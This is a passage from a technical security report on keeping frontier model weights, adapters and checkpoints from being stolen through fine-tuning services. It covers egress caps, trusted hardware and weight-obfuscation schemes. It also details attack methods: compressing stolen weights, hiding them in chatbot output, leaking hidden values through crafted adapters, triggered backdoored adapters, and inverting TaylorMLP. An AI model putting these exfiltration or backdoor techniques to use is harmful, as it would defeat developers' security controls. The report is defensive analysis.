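The service could also encrypt each artifact with a separate key and delete the artifact by destroying that key. This would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but unencrypted copies would survive. Deployed models are an obvious place for these. In 2024, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* promised encryption at rest for fine-tuned models only "when not deployed for inferencing". Programs that serve or evaluate models should therefore keep decrypted weights only in memory.

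Deleting an adapter can make a later theft harder to investigate, because an investigator who finds a stolen merged checkpoint needs something to compare it with. The service can delete the adapter but keep a few thousand numbers from the product sBA, a sample too small to be useful to a thief. If the stolen file differs from the base by the same amounts at the same positions, the investigator has probably found the job it came from.

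### Loading a file back in

A researcher may want to run an adapter on the closed base model after editing it outside the service or downloading it from the internet. The serving program then reads the adapter file in the same process that holds the base weights. If the program has a flaw in how it reads files, an attacker can take control of the program with a specially made file.

Such a flaw turned up in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates*. An attacker could hide code in a settings field of a GGUF model file. Once someone had loaded the file, a certain kind of request made the server run the code with the server's permissions. The field controls how SGLang formats conversations, so checking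 only the weights would have missed the problem.

When CERT/CC published its report on the flaw, SGLang's maintainers had not replied to it and no patch existed. The security company Wiz's entry, *CVE-2026-5760*, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that a later version fixed it. On 30 July, CERT/CC reported six more flaws in SGLang, including one in the part that loads adapters and another that could let an outsider copy all the weights from a server with no access keys set up. Frontier developers may use other serving software, but that software can have similar flaws if it reads complicated files.

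The simplest defence is to refuse files from outside. The documented Tinker calls load a checkpoint by its Tinker path, which points to something the service saved. Nova's restricted packages are stricter still, since customers can't create them. Keeping files inside the service also protects them from later changes. The service can check that a file is unchanged by signing it when it is saved and verifying the signature before every load. The signature doesn't help if a researcher's unreviewed code ran in the job that wrote the file.

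If researchers need to bring in outside adapters, a separate machine without access to the base weights should open them first. It can read the tables of numbers, discard everything else, check the names and shapes, and write a new file in the service's own format. The service should take settings such as the conversation layout from its own copy of the base model. An attacker who took over the separate machine would find no base weights, but the serving program would still have to treat the converted file as untrusted.

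An adapter file that contains only numbers can still be a risk because the uploader chooses every one of them. An adapter on the output layer could add one of the model's internal activations to the score of a chosen token. The gap between that token's logprob and another's would then change by exactly the value of the activation. By comparing the gap with and without the adapter, the uploader could recover a value that the interface was meant to withhold. A service that loads outside adapters should bar them from the output layer. It should also return only text, without logprobs, because adapters on the layers just below could probably achieve something similar.

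An uploaded adapter can also change what the model does. The model might behave normally in tests but write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the model works as an agent with access to the company's systems, whoever made the adapter influences what the agent does there. The service should run outside adapters only for the researcher who uploaded them, on servers that no one else uses, and keep them away from agents with access to the weights or to the service's own code.

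## Limits on outgoing data and official rules on derived weights

Keeping files on the server and checking adapters blocks only the routes that a developer has thought of. An outbound limit caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time, so it also slows a thief who finds another route. It works because a frontier model's weights are far larger than the text, scores and loss values that researchers normally need.

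### How a cap uses the size of the weights

If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the basic case for outbound limits.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (half a trillion weights at two bytes each), and the zone that holds them can send out 10 gigabytes a day, a little under one megabit per second. A thief who used the whole allowance undetected would need 100 days to get the model out. A million tokens of English text take up about 4 megabytes, so a thousand researchers could each receive that much every day and use less than half of the allowance. The cap doesn't affect incoming data, which suits fine-tuning because a job may take in a large training set but needs to return very little.

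A data centre that also serves the public needs a much higher cap on outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total. A cap that allows this much traffic would also let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte model in eight hours. A fine-tuning service for researchers should therefore run on separate machines from the public product, with its own much lower cap.

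The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues caps the rate at which data can leave each weight enclave and requires hardware to enforce the cap. An attacker who takes over a router can change a limit set in its software, but can't increase the capacity of a slow physical link. The draft gives no figure for the cap, so each organisation sets its own, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The draft also asks for monitoring of unusual traffic and hidden data, but the cap has to hold even if the monitoring fails.

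The draft states one condition: "This assumes covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary." An organisation that can't meet this condition needs other controls.

### Exports that don't fit under the cap

A full or merged checkpoint breaks this condition because it is as large as the model. A cap high enough for one researcher to download one checkpoint a week would also let a thief take the base model in a week. Under the SL5 draft, anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a checkpoint would leave on a disk that someone signs for.

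Adapters also make the condition harder to meet, but more gradually. A rank-32 adapter on every matrix of the one-terabyte model is 0.78% of the model's size, or about 8 gigabytes, so 128 exports total as many bytes as the model. If 200 researchers each export one adapter a week, a shared cap has to allow at least 1,600 gigabytes or so a week.

The table shows how long it would take to steal the model under that cap, under the cap of 10 gigabytes a day, and through a single account limited to exporting one adapter a week. The smaller copies are the same model stored at four bits and at one bit per weight.

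| Stolen copy | Size | One account, 8 GB a week | Shared cap, 10 GB a day | Shared cap, 1,600 GB a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 1,000 GB | 125 weeks | 100 days | 4.4 days |
| Four bits per weight | 250 GB | 31 weeks | 25 days | 1.1 days |
| One bit per weight | 62.5 GB | 8 weeks | 6 days | 7 hours |

The per-person cap works well against one dishonest employee, who would need more than two years to take the full-precision model. It works much less well against someone with many accounts. Eight stolen accounts could export the one-bit copy in a week, and each would look like a researcher exporting an adapter. The per-person cap also depends on software that identifies the user, so an attacker who controls the service can ignore it. Only the shared cap would still limit that attacker, and at 1,600 gigabytes a week it gives almost no protection. A service needs both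 caps, and the shared cap has to be low.

If a developer wanted even the one-bit copy to take a year to steal, the cap would be about 170 megabytes a day. A single rank-32 adapter would then use up the whole team's allowance for 46 days, and a rank-1 adapter, at about 250 megabytes, would use it up for a day and a half. At four bytes each, individual logprobs for more than 40 million tokens a day would fit under the cap, but a custom loss that trains on a billion tokens a day would need 4 gigabytes.

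Exempting adapter downloads from the cap on outgoing data would defeat its purpose, because a thief would then use that route. A service can instead give customers handles to their tuned models, so that only the models' answers leave the enclave. More generally, the SL5 draft recommends putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and summarising results before they leave it.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

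The one-bit row in the table is plausible. Companies that compress models need them to run fast, but a thief can compress further because he only needs a copy that he can repair later. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the stolen file. They split each weight matrix into short groups of numbers and replaced every group with the closest entry in a small shared list (a codebook). They compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times, then rebuilt the full-size model and trained it further to repair the damage.

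The test was MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The original models, which use two bytes per weight, scored 56.5% (Qwen2 with 1.5 billion weights) and 70.5% (Qwen2 with 7 billion).

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than two bytes | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
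| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model performed well after compression and repair. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing. The larger model did much worse, but Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, and more might have helped.

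The paper's abstract claims 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs", which is more than these scores support. The highest figure in the paper, 160 times for Llama 3 70B, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the original ones. Brown and colleagues didn't run full evaluations of that model. Their measurements suggest that bigger models compress more easily, and a frontier model is far bigger than any they tested. A developer setting a cap would be prudent to assume that a large model still works at one bit per weight until someone shows otherwise.

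Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the attacker could only hide data in a chatbot's ordinary answers:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

The time needed to steal a model by hiding its weights in its output depends on the model's size in bits, the fraction left after compression, the number of accounts, the number of bits each account receives per day, and the share of the output that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, the assumed values are 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, 200,000 accounts, ten pages of text per account per day, and a tenth of that text available for hidden data. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days at 32 times compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. This level of compression is slightly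 beyond the most extreme setting tested on the 1.5-billion-weight model, and that setting lowered the model's score by 8 points.

A single adapter export could leak more data than all 200,000 chatbot accounts would in a day. The accounts together would smuggle out 0.6 gigabytes, and one rank-32 adapter would carry 0.8 gigabytes if a tenth of its bits could hold hidden data.

A thief has to compress the weights inside the system that holds them, and Brown and colleagues note that this uses computing power a defender might notice. An enclave that runs only signed code would make compression harder still. But developers often serve models at four or eight bits per weight, so the enclave may already hold a compressed copy.

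Some defences change the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to have less regular weights, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also tried rotating the weights at intervals, without changing what the model computes, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could undo the rotation for a single layer fairly easily, but doing so for the whole model proved much harder. Rotation could therefore help against the slow thefts that a cap on outgoing data forces on attackers.

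Brown and colleagues preferred a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, its message could still be decoded without errors. They did not test attempts to remove the watermark. A service could put a different watermark in each checkpoint it stores, so that an investigator could trace a leaked checkpoint even if the service had deleted the original.

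### Making legitimate output smaller

The less data researchers need, the lower a developer can set the cap. Text compresses much better than weights do because a language model can predict most of it. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations. An ordinary compression program (gzip) reduced the text to 77% of its tokenized size. A method that used a language model's predictions reduced it to 18%, and adding a LoRA adapter trained on the same kind of text reduced it to 9%. Compressing text with a language model requires the sender and receiver to have the same model, and small differences in how their machines do arithmetic can make the text impossible to decode.

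Rinberg and colleagues go further and propose that the most capable models should only answer yes-or-no questions. A smaller model outside the protected zone would ask the questions and write the full response, so each answer would send out only one bit. They report that ten such answers let Claude Haiku, a small model, correct 7 to 38% of its mistakes on hard benchmark problems that the larger Claude Opus could solve.

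Most of that gain doesn't seem to come from the larger model. On a set of very hard exam questions, Haiku corrected 7.9% of these mistakes with Opus's answers and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, it corrected 6.9% with Opus's answers and 10.8% with its own. Opus could also see the correct solutions while answering, which it could not do in real use. The proposal is far from replacing ordinary access to a frontier model.

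Fine-tuning services have an easier way to reduce outgoing data, because a researcher often wants to know only whether a change helped. The service can run her tests inside the enclave and return a table of scores, which is a few kilobytes even for a long evaluation.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing traffic) in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. At that stage the limits mainly helped detect unusually heavy traffic, which could reveal a theft in progress that security systems could then block. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits gradually until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also found that the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

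The later documents show that the limits remain in place but not how far Anthropic has lowered them. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that the limits made theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The SL5 draft makes a stronger claim for a hardware cap, which should prevent the theft even when nobody detects it. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company's August report still lists the limits among ten notable controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. None of these sources gives a rate or explains whether a researcher's adapters and checkpoints count against it.

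Anthropic also says that the programme as a whole does not protect against sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Researchers who load weights in their own scripts would fit this definition, but many of them would not if they used a fine-tuning service instead.

The isolated network in the SL5 draft seems further off than an outbound limit on a single enclave, which does not require a company to isolate its whole network. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the present course, developers will probably automate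 AI research before they reach it.

### Which files count as weights

A cap on outgoing data protects only the files that a developer puts behind it, so it matters how official texts define those files. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers "frontier AI models passing capability thresholds designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". It places fine-tuning inside the enclave, but its definition of covered models and its rules on enclave boundaries don't mention adapters or merged copies.

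RAND's 2024 report describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". This definition does not mention copies, but a merged checkpoint clearly fits it. An adapter encodes only a change in the model's core capabilities.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its security appendix calls for them to protect the unreleased parameters of their most capable models and to harden the interfaces that can access them, for example by limiting the rate of output. It does not set separate rules for adapters. The Code's exemption depends on capability and covers any model less capable than one anyone can download. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act give more weight to a model's origin, because they treat a provider's later development of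 a model as part of the same model's life cycle.

The United States came closest to a legal definition based on computation. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, and the exemption appears to have applied to private fine-tunes of published models if fine-tuning made up a modest share of the total computation. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a controlled closed model should have stayed under control, because the base model's training would account for most of the operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

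Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a framework for US legislation that would count the theft of "a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident. Whether this would include the theft of an adapter depends on how regulators interpret that phrase.

None of these texts settles the matter for every kind of derived file. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Text | Full or merged checkpoint | Adapter | Distilled copy |
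|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues (SL5 draft) | Protected if it passes the capability threshold | Unclear, since it is not a model by itself | Protected if it passes the threshold |
| RAND | Fits the definition | Unclear | Fits as a model of its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Protected unless weaker than an open model | Unclear | Depends on its own capabilities |
| US export rule (withdrawn) | Controlled if the total computation exceeds the threshold | Unclear | Probably exempt if its own training was small |

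### Classifying by origin or by tested capability

A developer can fill these gaps by classifying derived files by origin, giving each one the same protection as its base model. The service knows the base model when the job starts, so it can apply the label immediately, without testing. A team that runs a hundred jobs a week could hardly run a full set of dangerous-capability tests on each result. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its February 2026 inventory of its models, which describes the capabilities of its miscellaneous fine-tuned models as "Presumably similar to underlying base models" and their alignment as not evaluated.

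Origin is a poor guide to how much protection a model needs when its link to the base is weak. For example, some developers use small models to detect misuse of larger ones. If a developer trained such a filter on text from its best model, a strict origin rule would require the same protection for both, making the filter difficult to run at many sites. Protecting everything this way also gives researchers more reason to look for ways around the rules.

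The alternative is to protect files according to what they can do, which puts the effort where theft would cause the most harm. Anthropic already does this with its separate commercial models. In February 2026 it required its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In its policy framework, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a capability threshold because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Distillation is one example, since a small training run can transfer skills that took a very large one to produce.

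Capability tests can miss abilities that a thief could later elicit, and they become less informative as models improve. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research are already saturated. If every new model passes a test, developers can't use it to decide which derived weights are safe to store with less protection.

A more basic problem with capability tests is that many derived files don't run by themselves. A file that held 1% of the base weights would fail every test, but a hundred different ones could contain the whole model. Merged checkpoints and difference files also reveal more together than separately, which testing files one at a time can't measure. An outbound limit avoids this problem because it counts every byte, whatever the file contains.

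Origin is therefore a better default than tested capability for deciding how strongly to protect any file whose numbers come from the base weights or from changes to them. Test results should be able to raise that protection, for example when a job removes the model's refusals. They should lower it only for a complete model that runs by itself and contains no base weights, such as a small student model trained from random weights. Adapters are harder to classify because an ordinary one contains no base weights but can't run by itself. A service can test an adapter together with its base model and count the adapter's full size against the outbound limit.

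## Returning weights in encrypted or hardware-protected form

A handle is enough for most researchers inside a company. But some tuned models have to run on machines the developer doesn't control, such as a partner's cloud or an outside evaluator's servers. The developer would then want to send the weights in a form that people there can use but not read. Chip makers sell hardware meant for this, and several research groups have tried to get a similar effect by transforming the weights.

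### Decryption inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system can't read its memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the TEE is running, so a remote user can check the program before sending it a secret.

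Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the AI developer, explains how a TEE can run a model without revealing it to the machine's owner:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. The TEE copies the file in, creates a temporary pair of keys, and sends the public one to a key server as part of its attestation.
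3. The key server checks that the attestation names an approved program, then encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key.
4. Only the TEE can read the reply. It decrypts the weights in its own memory and runs the model.

A service could return an adapter or a full checkpoint in encrypted form. The researcher could copy the file to another site, but only an approved program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could decrypt it. The developer could also stop releasing the key, which would prevent further use of the model once running copies shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a risk that a thief could keep the encrypted file in case someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption.

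The key server may be easier to attack than the chip. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy to get the key. The attacker could also run an old approved program with a known flaw, if the server still accepts it. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends generating and storing the keys inside the TEE, which removes the outside server but is harder to build.

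### What fine-tuning adds

The guide covers running a model and leaves training and fine-tuning out of scope, but it sketches two ways to protect weights before the model is run. The stronger is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the result there, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights. The weaker is to harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy once an encrypted one exists.

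A training program writes weights as well as reading them, so the TEE would have to encrypt every adapter, checkpoint and optimizer state before saving it. The program would also change more often than one for running models, because researchers regularly need new training features. According to the guide, one well-designed program for running models should serve many of them with few updates. Each new version of the training program has a different attestation, so the key server has to approve it and drop the old one. The server also needs a rule for whether the new version may open checkpoints from unfinished jobs.

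Large training jobs spread a model over many accelerators, which constantly exchange activations and gradients. The guide considers a single accelerator and doesn't cover the links between several.

Attestation verifies which program is running, not whether its outputs are safe. If an approved program returned a merged checkpoint in readable form, attestation would still succeed even though the weights had been exposed. A TEE protects the weights from intruders and administrators on the machine, but a service running in one would still need its checks on adapter formats and its limit on outbound data.

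### Gaps in current accelerators

The isolated area has to include the accelerator, since that chip holds the weights while it computes. Nvidia's H100 can receive encrypted data and decrypt it in its own protected memory. Developers can instead attach an accelerator without such features to a TEE on the main processor, but the data then travels between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this makes some attacks possible.

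Current commercial chips fall short of SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the main processor. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to block access from the rest of the machine on its own, so that a compromised processor can't turn off the protection. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, whereas the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during computation.

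These features take years to design into a chip. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist by then.

### Hiding the largest components

LoREnc, a weight-encryption scheme by Ahn and colleagues, is meant for models that run on phones. To make the published model useless on its own, it removes the largest singular components from each protected base matrix, four by default, and publishes only the rest. PiSSA moves the same kind of components into an adapter to speed up training.

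If L is the part removed from W0, the published matrix is W0 − L, and an authorised adapter has to supply L + BA. LoREnc splits L + BA into two parts. The four largest components become a key, which Ahn and colleagues assume stays in a TEE, and the rest become the adapter file. When the phone runs the model, each layer adds the published matrix, the adapter and the key, which gives exactly W0 + BA.

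Ahn and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A score for how well an image matches its prompt was 0.267 for the original model and 0.118 for the published one without a key. With the key, the tuned models produced the same images as before, apart from tiny rounding errors. The scheme added less than 1% to the running time of the part of the model they tested on a phone.

Spectral DeTuning, which recovers a base model from several LoRA fine-tunes, failed to recover the original weights no matter how many adapters the attacker had. This is probably because the attack finds what the copies have in common, and the hidden components are largely missing from all of them. Someone who extracted the keys for several adapters could build ordinary merged checkpoints, on which the attack should work again.

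Further training was more successful. One pass over 100,000 images raised the published model's score from 0.118 to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. Hiding 64 components limited the score to 0.187 but slowed the phone by 28%. In a smaller image model, dogs and aeroplanes were still recognisable with four components hidden, and removing them required hiding 16.

LoREnc would be a poor choice for a frontier model. In a matrix 8,192 wide, the four hidden components contain about 65,000 numbers, 0.1% of the matrix. A thief could look for them by training a rank-4 adapter, probably on far more than 100,000 examples. Ahn and colleagues also tried the scheme on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, where the published models predicted text very badly, but they did not attack either. They say they aim for resistance in practice "rather than formal cryptographic unrecoverability", and they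 exclude leaked keys and physical side-channel attacks.

### A transformed model that gave up its weights

TaylorMLP was meant to let people run a model on their own machines without seeing its original weights. It replaces the weights in the feed-forward blocks with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. The converted model gives nearly the same answers but can run up to eight times slower, a slowdown meant to discourage abuse.

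Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, showed how to undo the transformation. Each weight w appears in several coefficients, multiplied each time by a different derivative of the activation function (the simple curve that a feed-forward block applies to its internal values) at a hidden point x:

coefficient n = w × (n-th derivative at x) / n!

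Dividing one coefficient by another cancels w and leaves an equation with x as the only unknown. Suppose the activation function were x³, with w = 2 and x = 4. The first coefficient would be 2 × 3x² = 96 and the second 2 × 3x = 24. Their ratio is x, so the attacker gets x = 96 / 24 = 4, and then w = 96 / (3 × 4²) = 2. Real activation functions are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equation numerically.

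The table shows how many of the transformed weights Yang and colleagues recovered to within 1% of the true value. They used a desktop computer without a graphics card.

| Model | Transformed weights | Recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 seconds |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 117 seconds |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 418 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4 billion | 100.00% | 319 seconds |
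| Llama 2 13B | 2.8 billion | 100.00% | 571 seconds |

The largest attack would cost an estimated 22 cents on a rented machine. The few weights it missed were outliers for which the division lost too much precision.

TaylorMLP was published without a formal definition of security, so Yang and colleagues propose several. The weakest requires only that nobody can recover the original weights, and TaylorMLP fails even that. A stronger one requires that nobody can run the published model at less than the intended cost, which a thief might do by quantizing it. The strictest requires that someone given two candidate originals can't tell which one the published file came from. LoREnc would fail this test, because subtracting the published matrix from the right candidate leaves a matrix of rank 4.

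A broken scheme of this kind is hard to repair because the developer can't recall files it has already published. A TEE has an advantage because the developer can refuse to release keys to hardware with a known flaw.

### Copying a private adapter from what training reveals

Cryptographers have mostly studied a different case, where the base model is public and the adapter is secret. A company trains its adapter on a customer's private data, and the company wants to hide the adapter while the customer wants to hide the data. Several protocols hide the data from the company but show the customer intermediate results at each training step, on the reasoning that these are not the adapter itself.

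Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, showed that a customer can use such results to copy the adapter by training a new one on the public base model until it produces the same intermediate values. They attacked SAP, which reveals activations, and PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, which reveal logits. The base model was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights.

Activations from a single batch of 32 examples gave a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs in a film-review task. Logits gave about 94%. These figures are limited evidence of copying, because a model the customer trained alone on the same data agreed on up to 92.2% of inputs in this and two other easy tasks. The hardest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is better evidence, because the copies agreed on 83% to 93% of inputs and the customer's own model on at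 most 72.4%. The attack doesn't contradict the protocols' security proofs, which allow the customer to see these values.

Xie and colleagues instead propose VeilTune, a protocol that performs the whole training step by secure multi-party computation. Each party holds a random-looking share of every secret number. For example, 7 could be split into 1,000 and −993. Each party can add shares alone, but the parties must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers. VeilTune reveals only the finished adapter, and only to the company. Its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training, and it ran 3.5 times as fast as SecP-Tuning. It assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that an independent third party supplies some random numbers.

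A closed-model service couldn't adopt VeilTune as it stands, because the protocol saves time by relying on public base weights. The customer runs the first layers alone, and multiplying by the base weights requires no communication. If the base weights were secret, the customer couldn't run those layers, and every such multiplication would require communication. Yang and colleagues describe cryptographic methods as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, even for inference.

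The copying attack still matters for such a service. A researcher who is allowed to run another team's tuned model, but not export it, could use the service to train her own adapter to imitate that model's answers. She would not need access to the base weights, because the service would load them.

### Copying an adapter by asking questions

Such a researcher would see only the tuned model's answers. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an attacker could copy a model from its answers alone. The targets were image classifiers, each made by adding a LoRA adapter to the same public base model. The attacker knew the names of the categories, such as types of food or flowers. He had a language model write descriptions of them, turned the descriptions into pictures with an image generator, and asked the target to classify 10,000 of the pictures. He then trained his own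 adapter on the answers.

The main version of the attack produced copies that reached 83.1% to 96.6% of the target's accuracy on five datasets when it used the same base model as the target. With a different base model, the range was 48.9% to 76.1%. The paper's abstract can be read to mean that the attack reached 96.6% in both cases, but the results include that figure only for the same base model.

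Encrypting the adapter wouldn't stop an attacker from copying its behavior by querying the model and training on the answers, since this doesn't require the file. Keeping the base model secret makes such copying much harder for outsiders, but not for someone who can start training jobs on that base. The service could still look in its logs for warning signs, such as one account sending thousands of varied prompts to another team's model and then starting a training job on the answers. Wang and colleagues worked with classifiers that choose from a fixed list, and an adapter for writing or programming would probably take more queries to copy.

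### Weights that no longer fit together

A model can also be split so that no participant has all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a way for strangers to train and run a model together on their own computers. Each computer holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage, so the scheme keeps changing the weights.

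At intervals, one stage multiplies its output weights by a random matrix T, and the next stage multiplies its input weights by the inverse of T. To illustrate with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose the first stage multiplies by 3 and the second by 5, giving 15. If T is 2, the weights become 6 and 2.5, which still give 15. If a later T is 4, they become 24 and 0.625. An attacker who combines the 6 copied before the second change with the 0.625 copied after it gets 3.75 instead of 15. In a real model, the attacker would have to find a whole matrix for each boundary to correct the mismatch, and the stages discard T after using it.

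Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a matching set when a model has 8 stages with 10 copies of each and the attacker controls 0.1% of a large pool of computers. Their approximation suggests that without the transformations, the attacker would have every stage after about 100 rounds. With one transformation every 30 seconds, the attacker's chance of collecting a matching set within a year is less than one in a million.

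The researchers tested the scheme on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. With weights stored at four bytes each, the models predicted text as well after 10,000 transformations as before. Shorter formats require extra care because they let rounding errors build up. The transformations added 3% to response time, 10% to memory use and 1.6% to training time. The researchers also joined stages from different moments and tried to repair the model by further training, which took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train it from scratch.

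### What a frontier developer could use now

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported slowdown | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | None in the design guide | None given | The chip, the key server and the approved program |
| LoREnc | 8 billion weights, without attacks | Under 1% on a phone | Resistance to the attacks tried, and keys in a TEE |
| TaylorMLP | 13 billion weights | Up to 8 times, by design | Broken |
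| VeilTune | About 355 million weights | 3.5 times as fast as a rival, far slower than ordinary training | Parties that follow the protocol |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | About 1 billion weights | 3% when running, 1.6% in training | No attacker holding every stage at once |

Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that a frontier developer could plausibly use on its real models today, because cloud companies and Nvidia already sell it. The developer could start by encrypting stored adapters and checkpoints with keys that only approved programs in a TEE can obtain. That would protect the files from anyone who broke into the storage, and researchers could keep using handles. Running the training in TEEs would be a bigger step, and its cost at frontier scale is unclear. Today's chips would help against the criminals and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop, but not against a state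 that can physically tamper with the chips.

Long and colleagues' method of changing the weights might also help a single company protect against slow theft, the threat for which Brown and colleagues tested weight rotation. But a thief who controlled all the machines at once could save a complete copy on one of them and send it out slowly, and every piece would come from the same version of the weights. The method would therefore have to run in an enclave where only approved code can write to storage. It would also need testing on much larger models at two bytes per weight.

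Sending an encrypted checkpoint outside the company makes sense mainly when a partner or evaluator can't use the developer's own servers. The developer should release the key only for the length of the agreement, and only to a program that returns text and scores. The recipient would still hold a copy of the whole model, so the developer should send only a model it could accept losing if the hardware protection failed.
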